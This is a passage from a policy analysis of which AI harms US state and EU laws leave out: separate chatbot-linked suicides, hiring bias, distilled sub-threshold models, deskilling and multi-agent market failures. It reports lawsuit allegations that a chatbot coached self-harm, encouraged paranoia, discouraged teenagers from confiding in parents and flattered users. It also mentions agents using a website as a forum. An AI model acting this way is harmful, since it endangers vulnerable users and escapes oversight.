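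Manipulation offers the best chance to see whether that changes. OpenAI has promised to reassess its Frontier Governance Framework at least once a year, and the EU's AI Office can ask why the framework has no measurable tiers for manipulation, a compulsory risk. If OpenAI then began measuring its models' persuasiveness before release, while Meta, which has not signed the code, did not, the code would be the most likely cause.

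## Harms the definitions leave out, and the case for leaving them out

OpenAI tests how its models answer people who mention self-harm, although no American frontier law requires it. Those laws leave out many failures that hurt people, and some of these omissions are deliberate. The clearest omissions are deaths linked to separate chatbot conversations, discrimination, danger from models below the compute threshold, and harm that builds up slowly or arises among many systems.

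### Deaths in separate conversations

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports Iowa's allegation that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told it. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children and wanted policies that apply to the whole industry.

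Suppose conversations with one chatbot contribute to 300 suicides over a year. California's definition of catastrophic risk would exclude these deaths, whatever their total, because it requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, and each suicide is a separate incident.

A state could argue that the incident was the release of a faulty update, which reached every user on the same day. The broader July 2025 wording of SB 53 would have supported that argument, but under the enacted text a court would probably count each death as a separate incident.

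SB 53 might also exclude encouraged suicides because of the type of crime involved, even if a single incident had 60 victims. The law lists murder among the crimes that count, but California treats encouraging a suicide as a different crime.

SB 53's rules on incident reports might cover some deaths from self-harm. A loss of control that causes a single death is a critical safety incident, and the law does not define loss of control. If OpenAI trained a model never to encourage self-harm, but the model did and a user died as a result, the family could argue that OpenAI had lost control of the model. OpenAI would answer that it could still correct the model or switch it off, and specialists use the phrase in a sense closer to OpenAI's.

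European law covers these deaths more easily, since a single death can count as a serious incident. Somebody still has to judge whether the chatbot contributed, which is difficult if the person had been ill for years.

OpenAI tests for this kind of failure anyway, but it decides which results to publish and what score is good enough. Consumer protection law puts some pressure on those decisions. A company that advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers needs evidence for the claim, and a bad result it withheld can be used against it in court. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's Office announced a lawsuit against OpenAI and accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

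### What companion chatbot laws require

California has also passed two laws specifically about chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. A legislative analysis contrasted general models such as ChatGPT with services such as Replika, which companies market as companions. But the statute's definition does not depend on marketing, and its exemption for productivity tools covers only bots with no other use, so ChatGPT probably counts as a companion chatbot.

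Under SB 243, an operator must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of it. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service. From July 2027, the operator must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that gives the number of referrals and describes the protocols.

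A count of referrals shows how often the safeguard worked but not how often it failed. Suppose 1,000 users of one chatbot express suicidal thoughts and the chatbot refers 800 of them, while a second chatbot refers all 400 of its users who express such thoughts. The operators report 800 and 400 referrals, and neither report shows that the first chatbot missed 200 people.

According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to count how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide and to submit to regular independent audits. The final law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which gives operators some reason to check that their detection works, but it doesn't require them to report what they find.

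Governor Gavin Newsom signed the second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law.

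Adam's Law comes much closer than SB 243 to requiring tests. From July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. According to the bill text in CalMatters (2026), covered harms include foreseeable physical harm and severe psychological harm to a child, with no minimum number of victims. The assessment must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each covered harm, so an operator that has run no evaluations has no results to summarise, as under SB 53.

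The audits partly make up for this. An outside auditor must describe the operator's safeguards and document the tests of whether they work, so a lack of tests would show in the report. The first audits are due by January 2029, but operators with annual revenue below $500 million do not need one until 2032.

The bill also requires the attorney general to set up, by 2028, a public channel for complaints about companion chatbots. Parents may notice harm that a company's monitoring missed, and they have no commercial reason to ignore it. Their complaints could therefore reveal failures that SB 53 misses when a developer does not look for them. But complaints are poor evidence of how common a failure is, because many families never see the conversations.

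### Discrimination by a widely used model

Suppose a language model rates otherwise identical CVs slightly lower when the applicant is over 50, and 3,000 employers use hiring tools built on it. Thousands of people could lose a job offer. The state frontier laws would not cover this harm because it involves no deaths or property damage.

The EU comes closer to covering discrimination. Signatories to its code of practice must consider discrimination, but can drop it by explaining that older models discriminate too. The AI Act's high-risk rules will require makers of hiring tools to test them, though only from December 2027. In the United States, federal rules on high-impact AI cover hiring only by federal agencies.

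Developers test for social bias, and many of the public benchmark questions that Prandi and colleagues examined were about it. But a question about stereotypes is a poor substitute for comparing 10,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age. The company that sells a hiring tool is usually best placed to run that comparison.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 created a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) recounts. Businesses criticised the impact assessments and risk management that came with it. The state repealed the act in May 2026, before it took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, imposes no duty to prevent discrimination or to test.

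The new law applies to technology that "materially influences" a decision about a person's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. The output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking applicants. A company that sells such a system must tell its customers about the intended uses, the kinds of training data and any "known limitations". An employer or lender must tell people that it uses the system. If the decision goes against someone, the employer or lender must explain the system's role within 30 days and, on request, offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

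Requiring sellers to disclose "known limitations" can discourage them from testing, a problem that Polinsky and Shavell described. A seller that compares 10,000 pairs of CVs and finds that older applicants fare worse has to disclose it, while a rival that never ran the comparison has no known limitation to report.

Existing discrimination law has the opposite effect. Under SB 26-189, courts divide the fault for unlawful discrimination between the seller and the user of a system. A contract cannot make one of them pay the other's share, unless the user used the system in a way the seller never intended. Sellers of hiring tools therefore have a financial reason to find bias before an applicant does. The 30-day notice strengthens that reason, because applicants who never learn that software ranked them are unlikely to sue over it.

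General chatbots are mostly exempt from SB 26-189. The law exempts a chatbot that answers questions if nobody markets or intends it for these decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them. An employer that asks such a chatbot to rank applicants may lose the exemption because the employer intends that use, but the chatbot's developer would have no duty to document how well the model ranks people.

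The law also exempts tools used solely to summarise information for human review, so the disability-claim summariser is exempt, though its status under the federal rules is uncertain. A Colorado agency could use it without telling claimants, even if the summariser left out 3% of the important letters.

In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a legal challenge by xAI could delay Colorado's new AI law. As of 20 November, the law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). The two states' thresholds differ widely, so a company may have duties for the same system in one state but not the other.

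### A capable model below the compute threshold

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then uses its answers to train a small one with only 3 × 10^24. The small model acquires most of the large one's chemistry knowledge. SB 53 does not mention the computing used to produce training data, so the small model falls outside the law's scope even if it is almost as dangerous as the large one. The EU does count that computing, but the total could still be below its 10^25 threshold.

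Better training methods cause the same problem more slowly. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 6 × 10^24 in four years, below both the American and European thresholds. A fixed threshold thus covers fewer of the dangerous models over time, while growing budgets push many harmless ones above it.

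Compute thresholds remain in use because the alternatives are harder to apply. A threshold based on hacking ability, like the one in the White House's June order, can cover small models, but their developers have the least reason to offer them for testing. The EU's approach, which combines a compute threshold with a power to designate exceptional models, seems better.

Some companies test models that may be below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Twelve companies had safety frameworks by the end of 2025, although the tracker that CSIS used showed only xAI and OpenAI above the threshold months later. Having a framework does not mean that a company has tested its models, but developers seem to start thinking about severe risks before they cross the threshold.

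Specialised models trained on genetic sequences are more worrying, and the state laws exclude them regardless of size. Criminal law prohibits making a biological weapon, but it applies to the person who makes one and does not require the model's developer to check anything.

### Slow harms and many agents

Some harms build up over time rather than happening on a particular day. For example, radiologists at 40 hospitals might use an AI assistant to read scans for three years, after which they find 84% of tumours when working without it, down from 90%. No patient suffers while the assistant works, but when it fails for a day, the radiologists miss more tumours than they would have before they had it.

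A test before release could not have found the radiologists' loss of skill, since the assistant was accurate. The reading of scans on that one day might count as an incident, but the loss of skill that caused the harm took three years. State frontier laws exclude the case because it involves no single incident of a listed kind. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to include effects on public health, but dependence is not one of the code's four compulsory risks. The closest of those, manipulation, concerns people who use a model to distort beliefs. A hospital could detect the problem by having its radiologists read 200 scans without the assistant every six months. No AI developer can run this test, because it tests the hospital's staff.

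The law now partly covers children's dependence on chatbots. The bill text on CalMatters requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks, or using excessive flattery. Testers can check for all three behaviors in long simulated conversations. If an operator knew a user was a minor, SB 243 already required a reminder every three hours that the user should take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

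It is harder to establish whether children become dependent. OpenAI told Levy that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. An average can hide the users at risk. If 95% of teenagers spent 5 minutes a day and the other 5% spent three hours, the average would be just under 14 minutes. The share of teenagers who spend more than two hours a day would be more useful.

The other difficult case involves many agents. Suppose 200 companies let AI agents from five developers order their supplies. A false report of a shortage leads one agent to order a little extra, others respond to the rising price by ordering more, and within an hour a medicine has sold out across a whole region. Each agent behaved reasonably on its own. California's definition depends on whether one developer's frontier model "materially contributed" to a catastrophe, and each of the five developers could say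 that its model's contribution was small.

Evaluators could study failures among agents by putting several hundred agents from different developers into a simulated market and feeding them a false report. No single developer has much reason to pay for that test, because the failure might not be its fault and fixing its own agents might not prevent it. Yet testing agents one at a time is unlikely to reveal joint behaviour, such as OpenAI's agents using a website as a discussion forum. Competition law and financial regulation could apply to some of these failures, but usually after the damage is done.

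| Failure | State "catastrophic risk" | EU "systemic risk" | EU "serious incident" | US federal definitions | Other law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many separate deaths linked to a chatbot | No: one victim per incident, and rarely a listed kind of conduct | Possible, but not compulsory to test | Yes, from one death | Only false medical answers, in models that agencies buy | Consumer protection; companion chatbot laws |
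| Discrimination by a widely used model | No: wrong kind of harm | Possible, but easy to rule out | Yes, if it breaches protected rights | High-impact AI, for agencies' own uses | Discrimination law; Colorado's notices |
| Capable model below the compute threshold | No: outside the scope | Only if the Commission designates it | For the model itself, only after designation | Covered frontier model, if it hacks well enough | Criminal law, for the user |
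| Dependence on AI advice | No: no single incident | Possible, but not compulsory to test | Only after a listed harm | High-impact AI, for agencies' own uses | Professional negligence; Adam's Law, for children |
| Failure among many agents | Only if one model materially contributes to a large enough incident of a listed kind | Possible, if it stems from advanced capabilities | Only after a listed harm | Rarely | Competition and financial law |

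### The case for narrow definitions

Businesses want to know in advance what a law requires of them. Crenshaw (2026) made this case for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written in October about Colorado's draft rules for that act and the state's new chatbot law. The state's attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that this promise is not binding, does not define those words and gives businesses "nothing concrete to plan against". He asked for a year between the final rules and the first duties, and for a narrower test of when software influences a decision.

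His complaint about timing is fair, because companies would see the final rules only shortly before they take effect. But a definition can be both broad and clear. "One death" is as easy to understand as "more than 50 deaths", while California's narrow definition contains the vague words "material" and "foreseeable". In the same proceeding, EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations asked Colorado for stronger rules.

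Cost is a better reason for caution. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed an early version of Adam's Law unless legislators amended it. According to the California State Assembly, the Chamber's coalition called the duties overly prescriptive, and a group representing startups said the costs would be disproportionate for small firms. A hypothetical $300,000 audit would take 0.06% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $500 million, and 10% if it were $3 million.

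Legislators responded with the exemption until 2032, which protects small firms without narrowing the list of harms. But it can also cover a companion service with millions of young users and very little revenue. The number of users would be a better measure of possible harm than revenue. An operator with 5 million teenage users and low revenue could run a cheaper, standard set of tests first and do the full audit later.

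Officials also have little time to read test reports. For 2026–27, Colorado's legislature gave its Department of Law $46,190 to carry out SB 26-189, assuming the work needs 0.4 of an extra employee, or about 100 working days. If 1,000 companies each had to file one bias test, reading them would take all of that time, even at ten a day. A state unwilling to pay for more staff may be right to ask for fewer reports.

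The volume of chatbot conversations makes this worse. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day and one in a million goes badly wrong, a company required to report each case would file 36,500 reports a year. California's working group had warned that regulators could overlook important reports among so many. Near misses in internal testing raise the same problem.

Reports could, however, give aggregate figures instead of describing one case each. An operator could publish how many of 2,000 standard test conversations its chatbot handled badly and the failure rate in a random sample of real conversations, and report individual cases only when someone dies. An official could read that report in ten minutes and compare it with last year's. The figures would also reflect the 200 people whom a count of referrals leaves out.

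Defenders of narrow laws add that other laws already deal with ordinary harms, and the lawsuits are good evidence for this. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) described Kentucky's case against Character.AI as the first by a state against an AI chatbot and reported that some companies had already begun to change their practices. In August, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children and an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state, a sum far larger than any possible penalty under SB 53. Consumer law is also flexible. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) shows that the October suits cover hacking as well as harm to children.

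However, these laws usually apply after someone has been harmed, and few specify which tests a careful company should have run. A settlement changes one company's product. Meta urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, but they did not have to. Lawsuits therefore work better as a supplement to a testing duty than as a substitute for one.

A definition can also be so broad that companies withdraw useful products. In 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have restricted companion chatbots for minors. F3 Law's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* (2025) quotes his worry that its broad restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on their use by minors. A company that had to prove its homework helper could never upset a child might stop offering it to children. Adam's Law avoids most of this danger because it requires reasonable measures against listed behaviour.

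Widening "catastrophic risk" to include every harmful conversation would probably be a mistake. The specialists who test for nerve agents know little about adolescent psychology, and an emergency office has no use for thousands of reports about chatbots. A separate definition for each kind of harm, with its own threshold and regulator, would work better. But these definitions protect people only if legislators write them, and Colorado has just removed such a definition.

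### Newsom's worry about false security

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

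A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and applies most of its duties to even fewer companies. He can partly defend treating the bills differently, because SB 53 mainly requires disclosure and promises less protection than SB 1047 did. But a parent who reads that a chatbot's developer complies with California's frontier AI safety law could still believe that the law addresses the chatbot's effect on teenagers.

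The objection supports describing a narrow law accurately. California could require every system card to list the main harms the developer did not test for, which would take a developer an afternoon and help buyers see what to ask about. But the objection is a weak reason to reject the law, because a veto leaves small models just as unregulated and removes the duties on large ones.
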